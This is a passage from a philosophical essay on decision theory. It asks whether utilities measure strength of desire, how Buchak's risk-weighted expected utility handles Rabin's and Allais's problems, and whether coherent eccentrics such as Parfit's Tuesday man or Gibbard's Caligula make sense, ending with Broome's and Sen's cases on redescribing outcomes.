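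Lewis could doubt that Holmes's new states are really desires if they have so little to do with what he prefers. But utilities can also differ from desires in a less exotic way. Meacham and Weisberg point out that someone's preferences might satisfy all the axioms even though she combines her beliefs and desires by some rule other than averaging. Ana could be such a person.

Let "value" mean how much Ana cares about getting a job, on a scale where the village practice is 1 and the clinic is 0. Here are two people she might be:

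| | Village | Research | Clinic | How she ranks lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | by the average value |
| Cautious Ana | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | by the average of the square root of value |

Neutral Ana finds the sure research post as good as a 70% chance of the village because both have an average value of 0.7. Cautious Ana values the post at only 0.49, but she averages the square roots of her values. The square root of 0.49 is 0.7, and the square roots of 1 and 0 are 1 and 0, so she also gets 0.7 for both options. More generally, if a lottery gives the village with probability p and the research post with probability q, both Anas score it at p + 0.7q, so we couldn't tell them apart by their choices between lotteries on these jobs.

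They have different reasons for the same preferences, though. Both prefer a coin toss between the research post and the clinic to a 30% chance of the village and a 70% chance of the clinic. Neutral Ana thinks the research post is most of the way up from the clinic to the village, so the coin toss has more average value for her, 0.35 against 0.30. Cautious Ana thinks it is about halfway, so the coin toss has less average value for her, 0.245 against 0.30. She still chooses it because she doesn't like to gamble with her career and it gives her a better chance of avoiding the clinic. A friend who told neutral Ana to be braver would misunderstand her, because her choice doesn't come from caution.

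There are many more possibilities. Ana might value the post at 0.343 and average cube roots, which would make her more cautious still. Or she might value it at about 0.84 and average squares, which would make her rather bold. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's measure shows how willing someone is to gamble on satisfying a preference. Someone may be willing to gamble because she wants the prize badly or because she doesn't mind gambling, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

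One response is that the two rows of the table describe the same person in two notations. Lyle Zynda takes this view of belief. Suppose we replace each of a person's probabilities p (below 1) with 1/(1 − p) − 2. An impossible event then gets −1, an even chance gets 0 and a 90% chance gets 8. The new numbers put events in the same order as the old ones, and they lead to the same preferences if we use a suitable rule to combine them with utilities. Zynda concludes that only the order is real.

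Meacham and Weisberg think this throws away too much. We could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, although this affects how long she has to think before betting and whether habit can tip her decision. The same reply applies to value. If Ana thought the research post was barely worse than the village, we would expect her to hesitate between them and perhaps let a small convenience decide. We would expect neither if she thought it was only halfway from the clinic to the village. So the two Anas could differ in ways that people around them might notice.

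### Looking for other evidence

The most direct test is to ask Ana, without bringing in chance, which would be the bigger improvement, going from the clinic to the research post or going from the research post to the village. For neutral Ana the first step is clearly bigger, 0.7 against 0.3. For cautious Ana the two are nearly equal, 0.49 against 0.51. People make such comparisons, as when they say that their second child changed their lives less than the first, though a constructivist may doubt that Ana's answer measures anything.

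We could also replace chances with years. We could offer a doctor a choice between ten years in the research post and ten years split between the village and the clinic. If the value of a job simply adds up over the years, neutral Ana would want about seven years in the village to give up the research post, and cautious Ana about five. But Ana is a bad subject for this test because she would hate to leave a practice after five years. The test would work better on Ben, who only wants to be left alone.

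Her feelings are also evidence. Cautious Ana should be more disappointed to end up with the research post than neutral Ana would be, and more anxious while she waits for the result of a draw. But feelings can mislead us about what someone wants or believes. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Similarly, Ana may refuse a gamble because she is briefly frightened, without being a cautious person.

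Finally, if Ana is cautious by character, her caution should appear in other decisions, such as how early she leaves for the airport and whether she saves money for emergencies. This evidence is useful only if people's attitudes to risk are fairly stable across different parts of life. It also requires a separate estimate of what is at stake for her in each decision, because she might leave early for a flight only because missing it would mean missing her sister's wedding.

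If several of these tests put the research post near 0.5, we would have good grounds to call Ana cautious. But if the comparison of steps gave 0.6 and the years gave 0.45, we might suspect that "how much she values the post" doesn't refer to a single quantity. Greaves defends a similar claim about well-being in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave conditions under which the overall good is a sum of people's utilities. He took this to support utilitarianism, which says that the overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a person's utility may not measure her well-being. Greaves tentatively replies that, before decision theory, it was not settled which of several quantities words such as "well-being" referred to, so Harsanyi could reasonably choose one.

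The choice can matter in practice. Suppose a dean can either move Ana from the clinic to the research post or do another doctor a favour worth 0.6 on the same scale (assuming that the dean can compare the two people). The dean should help Ana if she gains 0.7, but the other doctor has the better claim if she gains only 0.49. On a view like Greaves's, there may be no fact about which number is right until the dean says more about what he is trying to measure. But neutral Ana and cautious Ana would still talk differently about the post and feel differently when they got it, and those facts don't depend on how anyone defines "value".

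All this counts against the simplest realist view, that a coherent person's utilities are always the strengths of her desires. Cautious Ana's desires have definite strengths, but her utilities don't match them. A realist could say that utilities measure strength of desire only in people who are neutral to risk, or that they measure a mixture of desire and caution. A constructivist can more easily accept that both Anas are possible, because he never claimed that the 0.7 measured the strength of a desire. He can allow that people want things more or less strongly, as long as he doesn't call those strengths utilities.

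### How much caution do the axioms allow?

Cautious Ana obeys every axiom, so a coherent person can be cautious. Economists have a standard model of caution about money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000. Her preference fits the axioms if her utilities for nothing, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, because the lottery's expected utility is then 0.8, less than the 1 she gets from £100. On this account, she is cautious because each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before. The textbook calls this strange, because a person who loves the thrill of gambling might also have less and less use for extra money.

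The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the account also has trouble with ordinary caution about small sums. Suppose that Carla has coherent preferences, cares only about her total wealth, and never values an extra dollar more than the one before it. Suppose too that, however rich she was, she would refuse a coin toss that would either lose her $100 or win her $110. It follows that she would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss for *any* gain, even a billion dollars.

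We can see why with some arithmetic. Let the last $100 that Carla owns be worth one unit of utility to her.

- Gains: she refuses the bet, so the next $110 must be worth less than one unit. She would still refuse if she were $110 richer, so the second $110 is worth less than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the first $110, and is worth at most 10/11 of it. So the second $110 is worth less than 10/11 of the first, the third less than 10/11 of the second, and so on. However much she gains, it is worth less than 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.
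- Losses: divide the $1,000 that she would lose into ten steps of $100, going down. Each step is worth at least as much as the step above it. She would also refuse the bet if she were poorer, so from the third step on, each is worth more than the $110 just above it. That $110 is a whole step plus $10 from the next step up, so each step is worth more than 1.1 times the step two above it. The ten steps together are worth more than 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2 units.

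Losing $1,000 would lower Carla's utility by more than 12 units, and no gain could raise it by more than 11, so she refuses the bet. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, mentions this result as one reason to seek an alternative to expected utility as a model of how cautious people choose.

However, this conclusion depends on both the axioms and the assumption that Carla cares only about her total wealth. If she dislikes losing money as such, we can describe the outcomes as gains and losses. Suppose every dollar lost matters to her as much as $1.20 gained. She then refuses to risk $100 for $110, but she would risk $1,000 for anything above $1,200. Her preferences over these outcomes are coherent, and they are easy to understand, because having $50,000 bothers her more if she had $50,100 this morning than if she had $49,900.

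The Allais choices are a more direct challenge. Here is the textbook's version, in which someone draws a ball from an urn:

| | 80 red balls | 19 green balls | 1 blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| First choice, risky | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |
| Second choice, safe | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice, where it guarantees £1,000, and the risky option in the second, where they will probably get nothing anyway. But the two choices differ only in the red column, and within each choice both options pay the same in that column.

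To derive the clash with independence, let S be £1,000 for sure and let L be a lottery with 19 chances in 20 of £1,200 and 1 in 20 of nothing. These are what the safe and risky options yield if the ball isn't red, which has a probability of 0.2. So the first choice is between

0.2S + 0.8(£1,000) and 0.2L + 0.8(£1,000),

and the second is between

0.2S + 0.8(£0) and 0.2L + 0.8(£0).

Independence implies that a person prefers the safe option in each choice exactly when she prefers S to L. She must therefore choose safe both times or risky both times, unless she is indifferent between S and L.

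Describing these outcomes as gains doesn't help, since they are gains already. The textbook suggests that someone who draws the blue ball after turning down a sure £1,000 gets "£0 and considerable frustration", which is worse than plain £0. This may well be true of some people, but someone else might expect to feel no frustration, perhaps because nobody will tell her which ball came out, and still want the guarantee.

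### Caution as a separate part of a person

Lara Buchak thinks that such a person can be rational and that expected-utility theory leaves out something about her. Buchak (2017) distinguishes three components in decision-making: a person's utilities, his probabilities and his attitude to risk. For a lottery that yields the better of two outcomes with probability p, her formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

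REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The person is sure of getting at least the worse outcome, and r(p) is the weight that she gives to her chance of doing better. The function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious. Suppose her utility for money is simply the number of pounds. A coin toss for £100 or nothing is then worth

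0 + 0.5² × (100 − 0) = 25,

so she would swap it for any sure sum above £25. Squaring the probability amounts to valuing a lottery as if it would run twice and she would get the worse of the two results.

In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt calls Buchak's rule for more than two outcomes a "worst-case-up recipe". We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. In the first Allais choice, the risky option gives at least £1,000 with probability 0.99 and £1,200 with probability 0.19. If r squares the probability, this option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200, or about 987, which is less than the sure £1,000. In the second choice, the safe option is worth 0.2² × 1,000 = 40 and the risky one 0.19² × 1,200, or about 43. So someone who squares probabilities makes both of the popular choices without needing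 any special feelings about the blue ball.

She also avoids Carla's predicament. When she considers each bet by itself, she refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin toss, whatever her wealth, but she would risk $1,000 to win anything above $3,000. That is still very cautious, and a milder r would lower the $3,000 threshold.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) supports counting r as a separate part of a person by objecting that expected-utility theory doesn't allow a decision-maker to care about the minimum that a gamble guarantees. Someone may know exactly how much she wants each outcome and how likely it is, and still have to decide how much a good minimum should count against a chance of something better. The function r describes how she decides. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a person's attitude to risk as concerning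 a gamble as a whole, not its outcomes one by one. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary, so she isn't saying that everyone should be cautious.

If r is a real part of a person, we should be able to identify it separately from her beliefs and desires. Neth describes Bob, who values money in proportion to its amount and will pay only 10 cents for a coin toss that pays a dollar on heads. If we assume that Bob maximises expected utility, we must conclude that he thinks heads has a 10% chance. But if he doesn't mind whether the prize is on heads or tails, he must think the coin is fair, and he pays so little because he is extremely cautious, with r(0.5) = 0.1. Neth can work out the whole function by repeating this test with fair lotteries of other sizes.

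We can use the same idea to find a third Ana. Like cautious Ana, she values the research post at 0.49, but she squares probabilities instead of taking square roots of value. A 70% chance of the village is worth 0.7² = 0.49 to her, so she too finds it as good as the research post. We then offer her a choice between the research post for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of the research post, a 35% chance of the village and a 15% chance of the clinic. The other two Anas must find these equally good, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.35 = 0.7. For the third, the lottery is worth 0.85² × 0.49 + 0.35² × 0.51, or about 0.42, so she keeps the sure post. We could therefore learn of her caution from her choices alone, which we couldn't do with cautious Ana, but only because the third Ana breaks an axiom.

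Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way is to include in the description of an outcome the gamble that led to it. The third Ana would then have one utility for getting the research post for certain and a lower one for getting it by luck. This restores coherence, but it makes the numbers harder to read as a description of her, because her utility for the post now depends on how she got it. She may sincerely say that the job is equally good either way. Buchak's version separates what she wants from how she takes risks, as her friends probably would.

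Other critics look at what happens over many gambles. Suppose a coin toss costs 40p and pays £1 on heads. Someone who squares probabilities values the toss at 25p and refuses it. But if she bought a hundred tosses, she would probably make about £10, and the unsquared chance of failing to make a profit is less than 3%. She would accept the hundred as a package, because her rule values it at the average result of the worse of two such runs, which is about 47 heads, or £47, and the package costs £40. So if she is offered the tosses one at a time and considers each separately, she turns down a series she would gladly have bought as a whole. Someone who values money as she does but maximises expected utility would buy every toss and almost certainly make a profit.

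This is a good argument for taking small gambles less seriously, and a cautious person can follow it by thinking about a year's small bets together. It is much weaker for choices like Ana's. She will choose a job perhaps four or five times in her life, the stakes are high each time, and a bad result may change which jobs she can choose from later. If she wants a guarantee because she can't count on luck to even out, her friends can easily understand her, and the law of large numbers gives her little reason to change.

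## Can preferences be perfectly coherent and still make no sense?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that a passion cannot be false. He allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a mistaken belief, but held that even then the mistake is in the belief. This happens when someone fears a thing that doesn't exist or picks a means that won't work.

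Hume's man can satisfy the axioms, because any assignment of utilities to outcomes yields coherent preferences. If the scratch has a utility of 0, the end of the world 1, and avoiding both 2, he would rather end the world than take a 60% chance of a scratch, since a 40% chance of avoiding both has an expected utility of only 0.8.

Hume's argument also applies to incoherent preferences, since circular preferences like Marta's are no more a false belief than the preference about the finger. Hume's followers could object to Marta's preferences by adding the axioms to his view, but they would still have no objection to the preference about the finger. Thoma's *Decision Theory* points out that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves must regard expected-utility theory as at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality.

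Someone could agree with all this and still find Hume's man baffling, because a preference that reason can't criticise may be impossible to understand. Philosophers have imagined several people to test both ideas.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. A listener who takes him seriously will probably try to find out what is desirable about the mud. She might ask whether it symbolises something, whether he enjoys it, or whether he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion and says that people can want anything and he happens to want this, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

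He could still satisfy all four axioms. Suppose his utilities are 1 for the mud, 0.6 for a good lunch and 0 for neither. He would give up the lunch for a 70% chance of the mud but not for a 50% chance, and he could answer any other question about odds just as precisely.

Now suppose he adds that the smell of the mud takes him back to the river where he learned to swim. We understand him at once, though his utilities are still 1, 0.6 and 0. His coherence can't be what made him intelligible, since he was just as coherent before he mentioned the river.

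Anscombe would accept an answer as simple as "I like the feel of it", which is why nobody finds a taste for vanilla ice cream mysterious. She also accepts that people do some things, such as doodling, for no particular reason. But she thinks we couldn't understand a man who found all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof, and said he did it for no particular reason. The mud man, who would go without lunch, is more like the man with the green books than like someone doodling.

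### Radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn uses the example to argue against the view that wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, and that such a disposition can give a person a reason to act. He thinks his disposition to turn on radios gives him no reason to turn one on.

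We can't yet check the disposition of Quinn's man against the axioms, because it doesn't settle whether he would choose one radio playing for certain or an even chance of three or none. Suppose he always takes the option with the highest expected number of radios playing. He will choose three for certain over an even chance of five or none, which averages 2.5. His dispositions are now as coherent as those of an amateur astronomer who maximises his expected number of clear nights. The two men have the same utility function, with radios in place of nights. But the astronomer could explain what he sees in a clear night, such as the chance to look at Saturn's rings, while the radio man sees nothing good in a playing radio.

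Whether the radio man has preferences at all depends on what a preference is. Yasgur's *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (2011) describes an argument by the economist Michael Mandler that the usual defence of completeness treats preferences as choices, while that of transitivity treats them as judgements about what would make a person better off. Mandler concludes that rationality can justify either axiom but not both. We could force the radio man to choose from any pair of options, but he doesn't think that any number of radios would make him better off, so it is hard to see why he should mind choosing in a circle. His coherence would be as much a brute fact about him as his disposition. And if a preference is a comparative evaluation, he has no preferences about radios at all.

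### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anybody. Yet on Monday he would choose agony the next day over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the pain on Tuesday will be far worse, that he is the one who will feel it, and that the calendar is only a convention.

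Suppose that on Monday, a man's utility for any course of events is minus the amount of pain it contains on days other than Tuesday. Agony on Tuesday gets 0 and a mild pain on Wednesday gets, say, −1. He would therefore accept certain agony on Tuesday to avoid a 1% chance of the mild pain, which has an expected utility of −0.01. These preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, as long as we count the same pain on different days as different outcomes.

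On Tuesday morning his utility function is different and counts that day's pain in full. It is coherent too, since the axioms apply to a person's preferences at a single time. But a hospital could exploit the change. If he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday, he will pay a fee on Monday to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday, and then pay another fee on Tuesday morning to change it back. He has then paid two fees to end up with his original booking, as someone with circular preferences might, although his weren't circular on either day.

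Unlike the mud man, Parfit's man can explain what he has against pain, but not why it should stop mattering on a particular day of the week. Many people understandably care less about pain in the distant future, because it is less vivid and may never come. But distance can't explain why he cares about pain next Wednesday and not next Tuesday, since Tuesday is nearer.

Parfit later used agony to attack subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons for acting come from her own desires or concerns. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel sets out an argument Parfit calls decisive, that subjectivist theories are false because we have reasons now to avoid future agony and these theories can't account for them. Sobel accepts that we have such reasons but disputes that subjectivists can't account for them. In *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, Shemmer (2020) divides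 the subjectivists who have answered Parfit into those who think that only present desires are basic sources of reasons and those who think that future desires are too.

On the view that includes future desires, Parfit's man has a reason on Monday to avoid the agony, because on Tuesday he will badly want it to stop. This seems a good description of what is wrong with him, since he knows what he will want and ignores it. But the axioms don't require him to care on Monday about what he will want on Tuesday. Shemmer counts only present desires as basic but agrees with Parfit that future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now.

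### Caligula

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. His utility for an outcome is the amount that other people suffer in it, so he satisfies the axioms as easily as the astronomer does. "Ideally coherent" also means that he has his facts right, that none of his aims conflict, and that no amount of reflection would change them. He is a problem for Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing the humanity of other people.

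Cruelty can be intelligible. A sadist can say that hurting people excites him or makes him feel powerful. Anscombe thought even "Evil, be thou my good", which Satan says in *Paradise Lost*, could make sense if the speaker despised goodness as slavish and treasured his own defiance. But the ideally coherent Caligula isn't after excitement or defiance. He would poison a well in secret as readily as he would preside over an execution, and he would accept a miserable life if it made strangers suffer more after his death.

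If we ask him what is good about all this suffering, he may have nothing to say, in which case he is as puzzling as the mud man. Or he may answer like Satan, in which case suffering is no longer the only thing he wants. We can then understand him, though his lack of any concern for his victims makes him wicked.

### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street discusses such people in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), whose subtitle calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics". They pose a problem for her view that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. This view is a form of constructivism about reasons, which is different from constructivism about utility. If she is right, an ideally coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, and someone who is coherently indifferent to Tuesdays has reason to choose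 the agony. Many philosophers reject her view because they find these results absurd.

Street replies that we should imagine the eccentric in much more detail. Parfit describes only one strange thing about his man, so we naturally picture the rest of him as a normal human being. But a normal human being who ignored future Tuesdays would be ignoring something he otherwise cares about a great deal. To judge the indifference fairly, we need to know what sort of creature could have it without inner conflict. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street fills in the story.

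One version of the case stays close to Parfit's. The man is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays only in advance, and at midnight his preferences change and he regrets what he has arranged. Street points out that he then has to plot against his Tuesday self on Monday, perhaps by hiding the hospital's telephone number so that he can't cancel. On Tuesday he tries everything to undo the plot. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. If Monday's plan horrifies us, this may be because he is making someone suffer against that person's will, and not because his preferences are irrational.

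In the other version, Street calls the man Indy, and his attitude toward Tuesday's pain stays the same all week. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle and feels detached from any pain on Tuesdays. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Indy feels the pain but stays calm and doesn't mind it. He doesn't dread Tuesday's pain on Monday or regret it on Wednesday. When he books the painful operation for a Tuesday, he seems quite sensible.

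Street concludes that an eccentric like Indy is not obviously irrational once we imagine him properly. On her view, what matters to a creature depends on the values it happens to have, so we have reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays because of our values, and Indy is not making a mistake by having different ones.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that he no longer minded his pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So he stops minding because his pain happens to feel different on Tuesdays, not because of the date. Anyone might prefer to have pains when they don't cause suffering.

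To separate suffering from dates, Chappell imagines a machine that can give someone any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will prevent his usual detachment from helping him, for instance by making him believe that it is Wednesday. If Indy wants to suffer as little as possible, he will choose Wednesday, but then he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and Chappell thinks he then looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

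This is a strong objection to using Indy to defend the original case. Without the machine, "minimise suffering" and "minimise pain on days other than Tuesday" may lead him to choose the same options, so we could easily mistake a sensible person for an eccentric one. However, Chappell's test doesn't explain why the man who chooses 10 over 4 is irrational. The reason can't simply be that he cares about something he wouldn't notice. Plenty of people would rather have a real friend than a perfect impostor, even if they could never tell the difference, and an observant Jew may keep the Sabbath although Saturday feels like any other day. These people can say what matters to them about friendship or the Sabbath, while the man who chooses 10 can't say what matters to him about Tuesday. If he could, perhaps by explaining that he offers up his pain on Tuesdays to a god, most of the mystery would disappear,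 even though he would still choose 10.

### Irrational, alien or misdescribed

Chappell judges the pure Tuesday man irrational, which implies that he has preferences and that they are defective even though they satisfy the axioms. Street's example of Indy suggests a gentler verdict, that an eccentric can be alien but intelligible. We don't share his concerns and might not want him as a neighbour, but given how he is made, we can see what he finds good or bad. A more radical verdict is that nobody could have the preferences in the story, so we misdescribe the man if we attribute them to him.

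Anyone who calls an eccentric irrational has to explain how he knows that the eccentric is the one who has gone wrong, since the eccentric's values fit together too. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell argues that wide reflective equilibrium supports realists, who think that some things matter whatever anybody's attitudes are. In this method, we adjust our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit each other and everything else we believe. The method is sensible, but a thoughtful Tuesday man could use it too and remain indifferent. We would have to say that he started from bad judgements, which may well be true, but he would say the same about us.

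David Lewis's principle of charity, which favours crediting people with sensible desires, supports the radical verdict. We need charity because behaviour fits too many explanations. Suppose Ana takes the job in the village. We would say she wants to follow her patients through life and believes the job will let her. But we could also say she wants never to see a patient twice and believes, wrongly, that the villagers move away every week. On either explanation, she has a good reason to take the job. If she stays for ten years and greets everyone by name, we can keep the strange explanation by attributing stranger beliefs to her. We don't take it seriously because nobody in her position would want or believe such things.

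Lewis takes a person's desires to be whatever states best fit his principles, so charity helps determine what people want and is not just a useful method for guessing it. There is no further, hidden fact that Ana really wants never to see a patient twice. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he uses the desire of Anscombe's mud man as an example of one so unreasonable that it is unintelligible. But charity is only one principle among several, and it makes allowances for a person's history, so we can still attribute bizarre desires to someone as a last resort.

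The radical verdict works better for some eccentrics than others, and it suits the radio man best. He has something like a tic, and we lose nothing by saying so instead of crediting him with a love of playing radios. A utility function fits his choices, but that proves little, because, as Thoma mentions, researchers have usefully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons.

Interpreting the mud man charitably means continuing to look for his reason. Perhaps he is joking, or embarrassed about his real reason. Some people crave soil or clay, for instance in pregnancy, and may well say they like the taste or smell. If no such explanation fit and he still gave up his lunch for the mud, we might have to call it a compulsion.

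Charity also explains why Indy is much easier to accept than the man Parfit described. If we met someone who booked all his operations for Tuesdays, the most charitable guess would be that they hurt him less on Tuesdays, which is nearly what Street says about Indy. Chappell's machine rules out that guess. If someone chose the machine on Tuesday, we would look for a superstition about the day or a misunderstanding about how the machine works.

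The radical verdict is least convincing for Caligula. He makes long and intelligent plans, learns from his failures, and always acts to increase suffering. Insisting that he doesn't really want people to suffer would be very odd. If we interpret him charitably, we may suspect that he enjoys their pain or wants revenge for something. But if he gave up all enjoyment and had nobody to avenge himself on, we would probably still say that he wanted people to suffer and that we couldn't imagine what he saw in it.

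Charitable interpretation is risky because an interpreter with narrow sympathies could decide that people with an unfamiliar religion have no real preferences. Considering people's histories reduces this risk, because we then ask what it would make sense to want if we had grown up as they did. We can reasonably conclude that someone has no real preferences only when no upbringing we can think of would make sense of what they seem to want.

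### Why coherence isn't enough

Caligula is the best counterexample to the claim that coherent preferences always make sense, since he clearly has preferences and we may be unable to see any good in what he wants. A defender of the claim could say that he is merely alien, as Indy is. But we understand Indy because we know about his detachment from pain, which we wouldn't have learned from his utility function. The defender could instead adopt the radical verdict and say that anyone with real preferences is intelligible at least to some degree. Then the claim is true, but Marta, whose preferences run in a circle, is intelligible for the same reason. On either defence, something other than coherence makes the person intelligible.

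A short utility function doesn't make preferences intelligible either. We can state Caligula's and the radio man's in a few words, but we would need far more to describe Ana's. If J. David Velleman is right that people understand themselves better when their preferences form one pattern, the pattern must also contain something they can care about.

Expressing a lasting character does not make a preference intelligible either. Caligula's preference for suffering would show in whom he employs, what he notices in a crowd and what he daydreams about, so it expresses his character more fully than most people's preferences express theirs. The indifference of Parfit's man expresses his character less fully, because it appears only when he plans ahead and conflicts with how he feels every Tuesday.

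But these cases don't show that coherence makes people harder to understand. The astronomer has perfectly coherent preferences and is easy to understand. And the mud man would be even more puzzling if he preferred mud to lunch, lunch to a twig and the twig to mud. To find a conflict, we would need someone who becomes harder to understand when she makes her preferences coherent. Ana, who couldn't bear a draw that gave her no chance of the village, is a more promising candidate than any of the eccentrics.

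## Can coherence be judged before deciding what is worth caring about?

Ana can't bear a draw that gives her no chance of the village practice. Whether this breaks the independence axiom depends on whether getting the clinic after losing a chance at the village counts as a different outcome from getting it without ever having had that chance. Describing outcomes requires choosing which features make two of them count as different, and the four axioms don't determine that choice.

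In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome argues that, because of this gap, nobody can consistently hold a popular view of rationality that he calls moderate Humeanism. Extreme followers of David Hume hold only that no preference can be irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that some sets of preferences are irrational, for example because a person prefers the worse means to her own ends or because her preferences break an axiom.

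### Maurice's holidays

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose case Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out in symbols. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. We would expect him to prefer home to the mountains too, but he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home, so he prefers to go mountaineering. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly.) If H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering, his preferences are

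H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

To remove the circle, we count home as two outcomes. Let H₁ be staying at home without having turned down the mountains, and H₂ staying at home after turning them down. Maurice likes H₁ best and H₂ least:

H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂.

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 now fit all three of his preferences. They also determine what Maurice should do if he can choose freely among all three holidays, which the circular ranking left open. Staying at home would then mean turning down the mountains, so his options would be R, M and H₂, and he should go to Rome.

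We understood Maurice as soon as he mentioned cowardice, before we redescribed his outcomes. We also understood the father who wanted to toss a coin for the concert ticket before we redescribed his.

### A recipe for making anything coherent

We can do the same for people whose explanations are much worse. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return and can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences form a circle, F ≻ R ≻ V ≻ F, and he can't say how the share he turns down could affect the return on the one he buys. Still, we can remove the circle as we could have removed Marta's, by putting "Fiat instead of Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen"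 at the bottom.

This works for any choices. We can label each option with the full set of options the person is choosing from, then assign a utility of 1 to whatever she would choose and 0 to whatever she would reject. These utilities can't conflict, because each labelled option belongs to only one set. If the options are lotteries, we also label each prize with its lottery. Every prize in a lottery she would choose has a utility of 1, so the lottery's expected utility is 1, and every lottery she would reject has an expected utility of 0. Since any assignment of utilities yields coherent preferences, she satisfies all four axioms no matter what she does.

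If we allow every redescription of outcomes, no pattern of choice can break the axioms. Broome considers two rules that would prevent this. The first, a rule about outcomes, counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second, a rule about preferences, lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but requires a person to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in such a way.

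The two rules have much the same effect. Suppose that reason requires Herb to be indifferent between Fiat instead of Renault and Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Writing these as F₁ and F₂, his preferences are

F₁ ≻ R ≻ V ≻ F₂ ∼ F₁,

which is a circle again. Maurice escapes if staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, because he then has a good reason to prefer H₁ to H₂.

A moderate Humean can't accept either rule, since both imply that Herb would be wrong to prefer F₁ to F₂ whatever else he preferred. If she rejects them, she is left with axioms that nobody can violate, and her view is no different from the extreme one. Her requirement about means and ends has a similar problem. It applies only to people who don't care about the means for their own sake, so a man who takes the slow bus to an urgent meeting can always escape it by claiming to love slow buses.

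### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen uses good manners to make a related point. Imagine a guest looking at a fruit bowl after dinner. She has these options on two different evenings:

- Two apples in the bowl: she can take nothing, apple *y* or apple *z*. She takes *y*.
- One apple in the bowl: she can take nothing or apple *y*. She takes nothing.

Her choices violate a condition called contraction consistency. If a person chooses an option from a menu, and we then remove some of the other options, she should still choose it. Anyone who maximises a utility function over these options will satisfy this condition (apart from ties), because the option with the highest utility on a long menu also has the highest utility on any shorter menu that includes it. The guest's choice on the first evening requires *y* to have at least as much utility as taking nothing, and her choice on the second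 requires taking nothing to have at least as much as *y*. Both can be true only if the two have equal utility, but she isn't indifferent between them, so no utility function over these options fits her choices.

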